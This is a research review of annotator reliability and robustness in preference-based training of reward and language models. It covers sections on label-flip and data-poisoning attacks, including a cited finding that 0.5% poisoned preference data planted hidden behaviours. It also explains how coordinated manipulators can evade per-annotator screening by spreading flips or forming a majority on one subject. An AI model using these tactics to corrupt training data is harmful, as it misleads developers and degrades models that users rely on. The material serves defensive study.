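Reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves each product βΔ, and so every choice probability, unchanged. Crowd-BT has the same symmetry when the scores are reversed and each q is replaced by 1 − q. The labels therefore fit equally well whether most annotators are sound and a few are reversed, or the opposite. If the population is evenly split, a majority rule cannot identify which group is reversed either. BoRaEM's good results in synthetic tests must therefore depend on further information about the direction, such as well-chosen starting values.

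Chen and colleagues deal with this by choosing the starting values of q. If the average annotator is better than random, they recommend starting with q = 1 for everyone and fitting the scores first. Otherwise, they suggest setting each annotator's starting value from their answers to a few expert-labelled pairs. They propose expert labels only for crowds in which bad annotators dominate, although Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as requiring them.

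*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in systems that learn behavior from comparisons. A reversed ranking of faces would be easy to notice and correct, but a robot trained on reversed scores would learn to do the opposite of what people want.

TriTrust-PBRL uses the signed formula with a neural network as the reward model. Its reliability parameter, called "trust", starts out equal for all annotators, and the reward starts at exactly zero for every behavior. The first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which all labels count equally, so it moves the reward toward whichever side has more labels.

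After that, an annotator's trust moves in proportion to the sum of

(y − σ(αΔ)) Δ

over their labels. Here α is their current trust, Δ is the reward gap and y is 1 if they chose the first option and 0 if they didn't. Labels that agree with the reward model push trust up, and labels that consistently oppose it push trust below zero. Random labels have no average effect when trust is zero, and otherwise pull it back towards zero.

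Hosseini and colleagues tested the starting point with four simulated annotators, each labelling a separate set of 256 pairs. The researchers ran every combination 200 times. The table shows how often the method found the correct direction.

| Annotators | Large random starting rewards | Zero starting rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
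| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, reversed and random annotators in a group of ten. With starting rewards set to zero, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. It did about as well as chance when the two were tied, and usually chose the wrong direction when reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Random annotators made little difference unless the numbers of reliable and reversed annotators were nearly equal. Two reliable annotators out of five can therefore be enough if only one is reversed and the other two are random.

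Every annotator in these tests gave the same number of labels. In real data, annotators who gave more labels have more influence on the first fit, so the reliable annotators need a majority of the labels rather than a majority of the people. Anthropic's 20 or so most prolific crowdworkers, who supplied about 80% of the data, could have determined by themselves which side the model treated as reliable.

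A few trusted comparisons could also show whether a model's scores are reversed. If the scores match 80% of those comparisons, the reversed scores would match only 20%. But neither a majority nor an expert check shows why someone disagrees. An annotator who sincerely disagrees with the majority on most pairs gets a negative reliability parameter, as a saboteur does. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting such a person's labels could override a valid preference.

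### When inversion helps

The robot-control experiments show that inverting a reversed annotator's labels can improve learning. Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust-PBRL on PEBBLE, an existing algorithm for learning from comparisons, and simulated four annotators who labelled separate sets of pairs. In a robot-arm task with one reversed annotator, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a system trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters suspicious labels without tracking who gave them, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and plain PEBBLE stayed near zero. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, while the other methods that learned from comparisons scored at most 570. The differences were smaller when a random annotator replaced the reversed one.

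An annotator who consistently gives reversed labels can be more useful than one who labels at random. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reversed one scored 533. Replacing the reversed annotator with a third random one lowered the score to 263. With 3,000 comparisons, this advantage had largely disappeared.

The researchers also ran Crowd-BT's formula on the same reward network in the walking task. Crowd-BT learned more slowly and levelled off at about 850, while TriTrust-PBRL reached 950. Both formulas can represent reliable, random and reversed annotators, so the difference may come from TriTrust-PBRL's other training adjustments. One of these reduces the weight of labels from low-trust annotators, and without it TriTrust-PBRL levelled off at about 550.

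The model can invert a saboteur's labels only if the saboteur reverses them consistently. When the simulated saboteur reversed a random quarter or half of their labels, trust settled near zero or slightly above it. This estimate is sensible, because labels carry no information when half are reversed at random and still carry some when a quarter are. The model gives all of that annotator's labels less weight, without separating the honest ones from the false ones.

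### Reliability in language-model training

Two recent methods apply these ideas to language models. Both can build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, uses Crowd-BT's formula. For each label, it calculates the probability w that the label is correct:

w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice, and q is the annotator's reliability. With q = 0.9, a label with p = 0.73 gets w = 0.96, and one with p = 0.05 gets w = 0.32. Training then counts the recorded choice with weight w and the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. An annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels.

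RGPO, by Huang and colleagues, fits Dawid and Skene's matrices, labels each pair with its most probable preference, and drops pairs whose most probable label is a tie. It gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote has an agreement score of 1, a 3–1 vote scores 0.19 and a 2–2 vote scores 0.

The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a reference model's answers. The percentages are win rates corrected for answer length.

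| Method | Language model | Preference data | Annotator identities | DPO alone | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | Based on UltraFeedback | One virtual annotator | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | Based on UltraFeedback | One virtual annotator | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | MultiPref | 227 real IDs | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | MultiPref | 227 real IDs | 36.7% | 41.1% |
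| RGPO | Llama-3-8B | MultiPref | 227 real IDs | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | MultiPref | 227 real IDs | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RGPO | Llama-3-8B | HelpSteer2 | Six list positions | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2 | Six list positions | 44.3% | 46.4% |

RE-PO's largest gain cannot have come from telling annotators apart, because the data had no annotator identities. Cao and colleagues treated all of those labels as one person's work, so the method estimated a single error rate and relied on the language model to find doubtful labels. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared reliability would show how much the 227 annotator identities add.

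Some of RGPO's gain may likewise come from discarding contested pairs. On MultiPref, it classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Filtering by the annotators' own stated confidence helped less, raising the Llama win rate from 35.6% to 36.1%. RGPO's largest gains came with another training method, SimPO. On HelpSteer2, RGPO raised Llama's win rate, uncorrected for length, from 12.3% to 25.6%, but the model had scored 31.6% before any of this training.

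These benchmarks measure the finished model, so they do not show whether the annotators with low scores did bad work. Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO's reliability estimates more directly by flipping known shares of labels in copies of a dataset. The estimates closely followed the true reliability with one simulated annotator and with two.

On MultiPref, the two methods score the same 227 people very differently. RE-PO scores most of them close to 1, with a tail of lower values, while RGPO's average score is 0.646. The scores measure different things. RE-PO assumes that an honest person sometimes prefers the lower-scoring answer, so it doesn't count every disagreement as an error. It also evaluates labels using a model trained on those same labels, which can make annotators seem more reliable. RGPO assumes one true label per pair, and its score also depends on how well a person recognizes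 ties. A cutoff of 0.6 would therefore have quite different effects under the two methods.

RE-PO also settles the direction of the scores differently. Cao and colleagues start from language models that already follow instructions well, so the model's existing preferences help decide which labels look wrong. RE-PO therefore relies less on a reliable majority and more on a good starting model.

### Treating single labels as outliers

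Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method that ignores who gave each label. Their method, R³M, adds a separate correction δ to the score gap of every comparison. A penalty λ on the size of the corrections keeps most of them at zero. If Δ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the best correction is

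δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0)

R³M therefore adjusts a label whenever the model gives it a probability below 1 − λ, which is 20% when λ = 0.8. At this λ, if the chosen answer scores 3 points lower than the other, δ is about 1.6 and the label's gradient falls from 0.95 to 0.8. No label can have a gradient larger than λ.

R³M, like the trimming method of Mandal and colleagues, picks out labels that fit the model badly, including honest ones, but it limits their influence instead of discarding them. When two answers' scores differ by 1.5, an honest annotator picks the lower-scoring one 18% of the time, and R³M with λ = 0.8 would adjust all of those labels.

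Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most of order s/n plus the usual statistical error, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n the total. As with a corruption budget, more data cannot remove the error left by a fixed share of false labels. However, the theorem uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes every correction δ zero. The bound therefore also holds for ordinary training and is not evidence that the corrections help.

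The experiments give better support. In three simulated robot tasks with three kinds of label noise at three levels, R³M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, adding R³M to DPO raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1%, as judged by Claude 3. On a summarization dataset, the win rate rose from 57.7% to 62.1%.

R³M adjusted 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. Claude 3 agreed with the adjusted labels less often than with the others, so many of the adjusted labels may be mistakes. But these percentages don't estimate how much of the data is corrupted, because they depend on λ and the adjusted labels include honest minority choices.

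### Persistent and occasional corruption

The bandit test, OCCUD, differs from these methods in what it assumes and what it gives the developer.

| | OCCUD | Reliability parameters | R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Groups with identical tastes and limited total corruption | Stable behavior, and usually a reliable majority | Few corrupted labels |
| Output | A list of flagged users | A number for each annotator | A correction for each label |
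| Identities needed | Yes | Yes, to tell people apart | No |
| Data needed per person | Often tens of thousands of observations | Dozens of labels to find a full reverser, thousands for rare flips | No minimum |
| Guarantee | A limit on the chance of flagging a normal user, after a very long start | Recovery of reliability under ideal conditions, such as a perfectly calibrated model | An error bound that also covers ordinary training |

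The reliability parameter β is a single number per annotator, like the residual test's statistic, so estimating it takes much less data than OCCUD needs. It is no more sensitive than the residual test, since both use the same information. If sound annotators agree with the model on 70% of pairs, the standard error of a fitted β is about 0.19 after 184 labels, the average per annotator in MultiPref, and about 0.59 after 19 labels, the typical number of choices per person in PRISM. Someone who flips one label in ten would have a β of about 0.78 instead of 1, a difference too small to show clearly with 184 labels.

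None of the reliability methods guarantees a limit on false accusations. A developer who wants a list of suspect annotators has to choose a cutoff and work out how many honest annotators would fall below it by chance.

The theories also suit different kinds of misconduct. Suppose 20 of MultiPref's annotators reversed every label. They would supply about 3,700 false labels, 18 times the tolerance of about 205 that the bandit theory recommends when C is unknown. A reliability model could handle them easily because each would have a long, consistent record and the other 207 annotators would outnumber them.

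Suppose 200 annotators each reversed one label to favor the same company. Those 200 reversals are within the corruption budget, but each annotator's fitted reliability would barely change because only one of their 184 labels was reversed. The budget's guarantee limits the total loss over all comparisons, so the scores for that company's products could still be badly wrong.

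## How much influence can deliberate manipulators keep after screening?

Manipulators who falsify only some of their labels can keep most of their influence after a developer screens annotators one at a time. A corruption budget still covers the false labels that pass screening, because it allows for the worst possible choice of false labels. But its guarantee is already weak when 1% of the data is false. The actual harm depends heavily on which labels the manipulators flip.

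### Measured harm from flipped labels

Early studies reported large effects from very small shares of poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on the inner workings of reward models, reports that Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) planted hidden behaviors in language models with 0.5% poisoned preference data, and that Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models in eight scenarios. It found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. An annotator who only chooses between two given answers has less freedom than some of these attackers had, because poisoned data can include text that the attacker wrote.

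In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured the effect of flips alone. They used DPO to train simple models on 160,000 comparisons from a dataset of Reddit posts, representing each answer with 384 numbers. In these models, a flip shifts the training gradient by an amount that is fixed for each pair and larger when the two answers are less alike. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs where a flip has the largest effect, and on pairs where a flip pushes the model towards a chosen target.

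They then compared each model with one trained on clean labels, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. For scale, a shift from 50–50 to 64–36 in a choice between two options has a divergence of about 0.04, and a shift from 50–50 to 83–17 has a divergence of about 0.29.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target |
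|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removal of the 30% of pairs with the most leverage | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

With ordinary training, the targeted flips moved the model seven times as far as the same number of random ones. The correction for random noise assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong. It reduced the effect of random flips by three quarters but nearly quadrupled the effect of targeted ones. Removing the pairs with the most leverage worked well when the attacker had flipped those pairs, but only 42% of the targeted flips were among them, and the removal also discarded many honest labels.

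Yang and colleagues describe flipping 30% of the labels as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They also ran smaller targeted attacks on three datasets of 6,000 comparisons each, measuring divergence over two answers instead of 100. Divergence was 0.010 to 0.015 with 5% of the labels flipped and 0.071 to 0.120 with 30% flipped. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model helped at 20% and 30%, but at 5%, models trained with the penalty ended up at least twice as far from the clean model as undefended ones. They did not test a 1% attack, and divergence measures how much a model changed, not whether its answers got worse.

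### Twenty-five manipulators among 500 annotators

Suppose 500 annotators give 200 labels each, and 25 of them flip one in five of their labels. Together they flip 1,000 labels, or 1% of the data. If sound annotators agree with the reward model on 70% of pairs, a manipulator agrees on 62% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). Over 200 labels, a manipulator averages 124 agreements, compared with 140 for a sound annotator.

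With a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the residual test flags people with 115 agreements or fewer. Each manipulator has about a 12% chance of scoring that low, so the test flags about 3 of the 25 on average, and about 880 flips remain. There is a 4% chance that it flags no manipulators.

With a looser cutoff of z = −2, the test would flag about 17 manipulators and leave about 330 flips in the data, but it would also flag about 11 of the 475 honest annotators. The developer would need other evidence to tell the two groups apart. These figures depend on the reward model being perfectly calibrated and on honest annotators all agreeing with it equally often.

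Manipulators can evade the test by spreading the flips across more annotators. If 100 annotators flipped 10 labels each, the total would still be 1,000, but each person's chance of being flagged would fall to about 0.1%, so the test would probably catch nobody.

### What a budget guarantees for the remaining flips

The corruption budget C counts false labels regardless of who gave them, so removing three manipulators just lowers it from 1,000 to about 880. A bound for that budget holds whichever 880 labels are false, even if the manipulators chose them together.

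However, the bound is loose. With 50 features and 100,000 labels, screening lowers the regret bound of Di and colleagues from 65,800 to 59,800, while the largest possible loss is 100,000. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and κ, and including κ makes the bound too large to guarantee anything. The 880 flips are nearly three times √T, the theory's recommended tolerance when C is unknown.

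Strictly, that bound applies only if the algorithm chose which pairs to show. For a fixed dataset with incomplete coverage, the √ε rate from Nika and colleagues gives about 9% when 0.9% of the labels are false, before other factors are included.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for fixed datasets that covers every set of at most K flips, where the developer chooses K. The proof bounds how far the flips and the defense can shift the average gradient, then divides by the curvature of the training loss to bound how far the model's parameters can move. For 880 flips and 384 features, the most favorable case gives a gradient shift of 0.053 and a curvature of 0.0026, so the parameters can move by up to about 20. The bound on KL divergence is half the square of that distance, or about 200. The measured divergence in the experiment with 30% targeted flips was 0.289.

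This guarantee fails if K is smaller than the true number of flips, which tuning doesn't reveal. When Yang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and picked the K that brought the model closest to the clean one, that K was too small in 21 of 36 cases. Picking K this way also required a clean model for comparison, which a developer would not have.

### A rater who always gives the same answer

Models with parameters for each annotator do better against crude manipulation. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines the judgements of people and language models by fitting a confusion matrix for each person and a position bias for each language model. Its simulation of 1,000 comparisons included two ordinary human raters, two language-model judges and one adversarial rater who always answered A. The true verdict was A in 40% of cases, B in 40% and a tie in 20%.

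The system estimated that the adversarial rater answered A with probability 1, whatever the true verdict. That rater's labels therefore give no evidence for any verdict and drop out of the calculation. Adding the rater raised the average uncertainty of the verdicts only from 0.8176 to 0.8177, and the error in the expert rater's estimated matrix fell from 0.065 to 0.048.

This is an easy case because a confusion matrix can describe the rater's behavior exactly, the rater has no accomplices, and four other evaluators judge every item. A selective manipulator is harder to handle because the model assumes that each person behaves the same way on every subject. Suppose an annotator is normally right 90% of the time but reverses every label on a subject that makes up 5% of the work. Their overall accuracy is 86%. If each pair has only two possible verdicts, the model treats their label on that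 subject as evidence of about 6 to 1 for the answer they marked, when it is actually evidence of 9 to 1 against it.

### Coordinated annotators

BayesJudge and the Dawid-Skene model both treat annotators' errors as independent. If three annotators who are each right 80% of the time choose A, these models calculate the odds in favor of A as 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If one person made the decision and the other two copied it, the odds should be only 4 to 1.

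Testing annotators one at a time cannot reveal coordination. In the example above, each of the 25 manipulators has the same 12% chance of being flagged whether they choose their flips separately or agree on them in advance. But agreeing lets them flip the same pairs, where together they can outvote the honest annotators. Flips chosen separately mostly fall on different pairs, and honest annotators can outvote them if each pair has several labels.

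A developer can look for coordination by comparing the residuals of two annotators who labelled the same pairs. After subtracting each person's average residual, the developer multiplies the two residuals for each shared pair and averages the products. If honest annotators err independently and the reward model is right, the average should be close to zero. A positive average means they tend to depart from the model on the same pairs.

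If two manipulators flip the same fifth of the comparisons, they each agree with the model 30% of the time on those comparisons and 70% of the time on the rest. The covariance of their residuals is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4², or about 0.026. Dividing by the variance, 0.62 × 0.38, gives a correlation of about 0.11. But 500 annotators form 124,750 pairs, so screening them all requires a very strict cutoff. At that cutoff, detecting a correlation of 0.11 would take about 2,800 shared comparisons, and each annotator in the example labelled only 200.

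People who submit identical answers are much easier to find. Two independent annotators who each agree with the model 70% of the time give the same answer on 58% of comparisons, so 28 identical answers out of 28 would be enough to flag two annotators, even when screening everyone. But with four labels per comparison and random assignment, two annotators in the example share only 1.2 comparisons on average. Giving everyone the same 30 comparisons would create enough overlap, but it would use 15% of all the labels.

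The developer could also use the same 30 comparisons to test larger groups. Suppose the developer already has a reason to examine 25 people, such as a shared recruitment source. These people form 300 pairs, which gives 9,000 products of residuals. The average correlation would vary by only about 0.01 by chance, so a value of 0.11 would stand out clearly if the shared comparisons include the kind the group targets.

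No published study appears to have tried this on colluding preference annotators. Correlated residuals are also weak evidence of intent, because people with similar tastes will disagree with the model on the same comparisons. An error in the model can also make everyone's residuals correlate. The developer can remove the effect of that error by subtracting the average residual on each comparison, but the effect of shared tastes will remain.

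### A coordinated majority on one subject

Manipulators who make up a small share of all annotators can still be a majority on one subject. Suppose a developer sends every comparison in a less common language to the 40 annotators who speak it, and 25 of them reverse their labels in that language but answer honestly elsewhere. If honest annotators pick the better answer 70% of the time, the 40 together pick it 45% of the time ((25 × 30% + 15 × 70%)/40). A reward model that learns preferences in that language from these labels will favor the worse answer.

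A residual test for that language would then flag honest annotators and miss manipulators. If each annotator gives 100 labels, the model predicts that each will agree with it about 55 times. An honest annotator agrees about 30 times, so z = −5. A manipulator agrees about 70 times, so z = +3, which is below the cutoff of 3.72.

Giving each person a single reliability parameter wouldn't help either, because all 40 annotators look sound on their other work. Their votes would count equally in this language, and the manipulators would win. Sound annotators must therefore outweigh reversed ones on each subject as well as in the whole dataset. If they don't, the developer needs outside evidence, such as labels from trusted speakers of the language.

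BayesJudge's test on real data shows how much influence a majority can have, even when its members aren't coordinating. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated summaries of news articles. Using only human labels, the model correctly predicted 68.9% of the crowdworkers' held-out labels but only 43.7% of the experts', because the crowdworkers dominated the consensus. Adding judgements from GPT-4o-mini, a language model, raised the figure for experts to 65.3% and lowered it for crowdworkers to 42.3%. Outside evidence can overrule a majority, but the developer has to decide whether to trust that evidence.

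### Annotators who exaggerate sincere views

Some annotators misreport their preferences to pull the model towards what they actually want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features. In terms of answers, suppose one annotator cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B 0.75, so the developer should choose A.

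Now suppose the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Their reported value falls from 0.5 to 0 for A and stays at 0.75 for B. The totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer chooses B. This raises the first annotator's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

OCCUD would treat this annotator as a normal user with unusual tastes, not a corrupted one, because their labels all follow one stable set of preferences. But those preferences are invented, so the labels are not truthful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator would choose B over A 56% of the time when labeling honestly and 68% of the time when pretending. The pretense changes about 12 labels in 100, all in favor of B, which the person really does prefer.

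Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method fits each annotator's preferences separately and then maximizes the average, one strategic annotator can reduce the average benefit to almost nothing in the worst case. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Ordinary pooled training limits this influence, because a person who gives 200 of 100,000 labels supplies only 0.2% of the evidence.

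A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options. With k annotators, its average benefit in the worst case is therefore at most 1/k of the best possible, or 0.2% for 500 annotators.

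They avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently, and by accepting a small incentive to misreport. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable estimates consistent with the data. Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. If the last one reports 3.0 instead, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but the median stays at 0.3.

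Even when everyone is honest, the median in this example understates the average weight on brevity, which matters because the aim is to maximize the average benefit. The method also needs a great deal of data from each person. With d features, k annotators and n labels from each, the loss is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. For 50 features, 500 annotators and 200 labels each, the first term is about 0.3 and the second is 250. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take more than a billion labels per person.

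Annotators may also gain influence without giving any false labels. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-duplicates of existing answers can change the rewards that standard training learns. Where annotators write their own prompts, someone could have this effect by repeatedly returning to the same question, even if they answered sincerely every time and the corruption budget was therefore zero. The paper proposes a training method that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

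## Do careless and inconsistent annotators look like rare corruption?

Carelessness tests the theory differently from sabotage because careless annotators don't choose their errors to evade a screen. A corruption budget is useful only if there are few false labels in total. OCCUD, the per-user test of Wang and colleagues, also requires those labels to come from a small fraction of annotators, because it compares each annotator with a group that should be mostly reliable.

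### Mass spam at a labelling company

Scale AI supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Scale AI's work for Google. A programme called "Bulba Experts" was supposed to employ specialists to help train Google's AI systems. During 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

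Former workers told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required. Reviewers couldn't catch every spammer, so many got paid, and some who were caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. One former manager said the company had "dumped 800 spammers" into a single team. Staff were instructed in memos to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have excluded honest workers there too.

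A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received any data. The reporting doesn't give the share of labels that were bad or the share that reached Google, so we can't get a value for the corruption budget C from it. But if the manager's account is right, bad annotators can arrive in the hundreds.

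A test that compares people with their colleagues can miss such a group. Suppose 400 of 500 annotators click at random and the other 100 pick the better answer 70% of the time. Together they pick it 54% of the time, and a reward model trained on their labels predicts that rate. The residual test then needs about 3,200 labels from a random clicker to detect them, compared with 113 when nearly all annotators are sound. A sound annotator would stand out after about 200 labels, because they agree with the model's predictions too often.

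### Labels copied from a chatbot

Scale AI's contributors submitted so much machine-written text that supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. A preference label is only a choice, so an annotator who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice leaves no text to check, unless the task also asks for a written reason.

Labels copied from a chatbot may also look better than careless ones. If the chatbot picks the better answer as often as a sound annotator, the copied labels would pass the residual test, but everyone who copies from it makes the same mistakes. As with colluding annotators, their agreement gives no more evidence than a single label, but a model that assumes errors are independent would treat it as especially strong evidence.

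Careful annotators can also make shared errors. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale AI documents, including instructions and training data for major clients, that anyone with the link could open, and some were editable. If an outsider had altered an instruction, every annotator who followed it would have made the same mistake in good faith.

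### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether annotators who, unlike spammers, are doing the task always have a preference to report. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions often changed between interviews, as though many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

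A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. It has some basis, but a change of wording can alter it. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Careless and inconsistent choices are not always corruption in the bandit sense. If two greetings are equally good, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a random choice, so an annotator who has no preference between them uses none of the corruption budget. Someone who would pick A in 75% of contexts behaves like an annotator with a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be reasonable. Choices do use the budget when one answer is better and the annotator doesn't respond to the difference, or when the annotator responds to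 something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers.

### How often people contradict themselves

To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had scored similar material twice. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100.

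The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then matched prompts by the cosine similarity of their lists, where 1 means the same direction. The cutoff was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a matched pair inconsistent if the same person's scores for it were at least 15 points apart, about one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets.

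| Dataset | Matched pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Pooled rate | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

A pooled rate and a median can differ because the pooled rate gives more weight to people with more pairs. If one annotator is inconsistent on 9 of 90 pairs and two others on 3 of 5 each, the pooled rate is 15% and the median is 60%. But this weighting probably doesn't explain the large difference in PRISM. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same cutoff of 0.9, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits that larger pool much better than it fits the 683 pairs.

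The larger pool is a poor measure of inconsistency. PRISM participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt. The dataset totals from Kirk and colleagues imply at least 42,000 pairs of answers to the same opening prompt, nearly as many as the whole pool. Most pairs in the pool are therefore probably different answers that the participant compared side by side. The purpose of the task is to give those answers different scores, so the 56.4% can't show that the typical annotator is unreliable.

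The 19.9% figure also needs careful interpretation. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, differences in the prompts or answers could explain at least part of the gap between the person's scores.

### Forty-four exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. They read each case and sorted it into one of four categories.

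| Category | Cases | Share | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

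The researchers put all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk in the first category, along with seven of the eight about facts. This pattern partly reflects their method, because they used the type of content to decide whether a stable preference was plausible. They acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently. They also selected only cases with large gaps, so the 57% is a share of these inconsistencies and does not measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

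PRISM's design suggests another explanation for some of the cases. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), at each turn after the first, participants scored two responses from the model they had rated highest. Those two responses could be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" that mentions an earlier discussion of slavery and racism. The same exchange is unlikely to have happened word for word in two separate conversations, so the participant probably saw both copies at once.

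Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the slider rests if nobody moves it. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of 50, so some of these participants may have scored one copy and skipped the other, rather than changed their minds.

Kirk and colleagues also examined 44 other cases, not selected for large score gaps, in which models had given the same participant identical answers, nearly always to a single prompt. The participant's scores for the identical answers differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8. When different participants scored the same answer to the same prompt, their scores spanned 35.4 points on average. Identical answers shown side by side are easy to score alike, so this is a favorable test of consistency, but the results don't suggest that most people score at random.

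### The same request in different words

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two requests meant the same thing in three pairs, and expected different ratings in the other four. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, and the other asked more broadly about pupils' personal details.

The 35.7% rate counts every large gap as inconsistent, including the expected ones. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, the annotator rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers had predicted. Their later analysis counts these responses as consistent.

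The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Gaps above 30 points were less common for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for technical requests about software security (22%) and nuclear reactors (24%). One annotator gave 100 to one reactor request and 0 to the other.

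Even these requests may not be fully equivalent, because only one researcher judged them to be so. Annotators rated one reactor request 15 points higher than the other on average. The wording may have swayed them, or many may have seen a real difference. In the four pairs where one request was expected to be rated higher, annotators rated the less harmful request clearly higher in 8% of cases.

PluriHarms also differs from preference labelling because its annotators rated requests, not answers. Preference annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so an effect of the prompt's wording may largely cancel out.

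### Errors in one direction

Random errors that are equally common in everyone's work do limited damage to a ranking. If every annotator ignores the answers and clicks at random 10% of the time, a true score gap of 1 looks like 0.89 and a gap of 3 looks like 2.28. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, although errors that favor one side can change that order.

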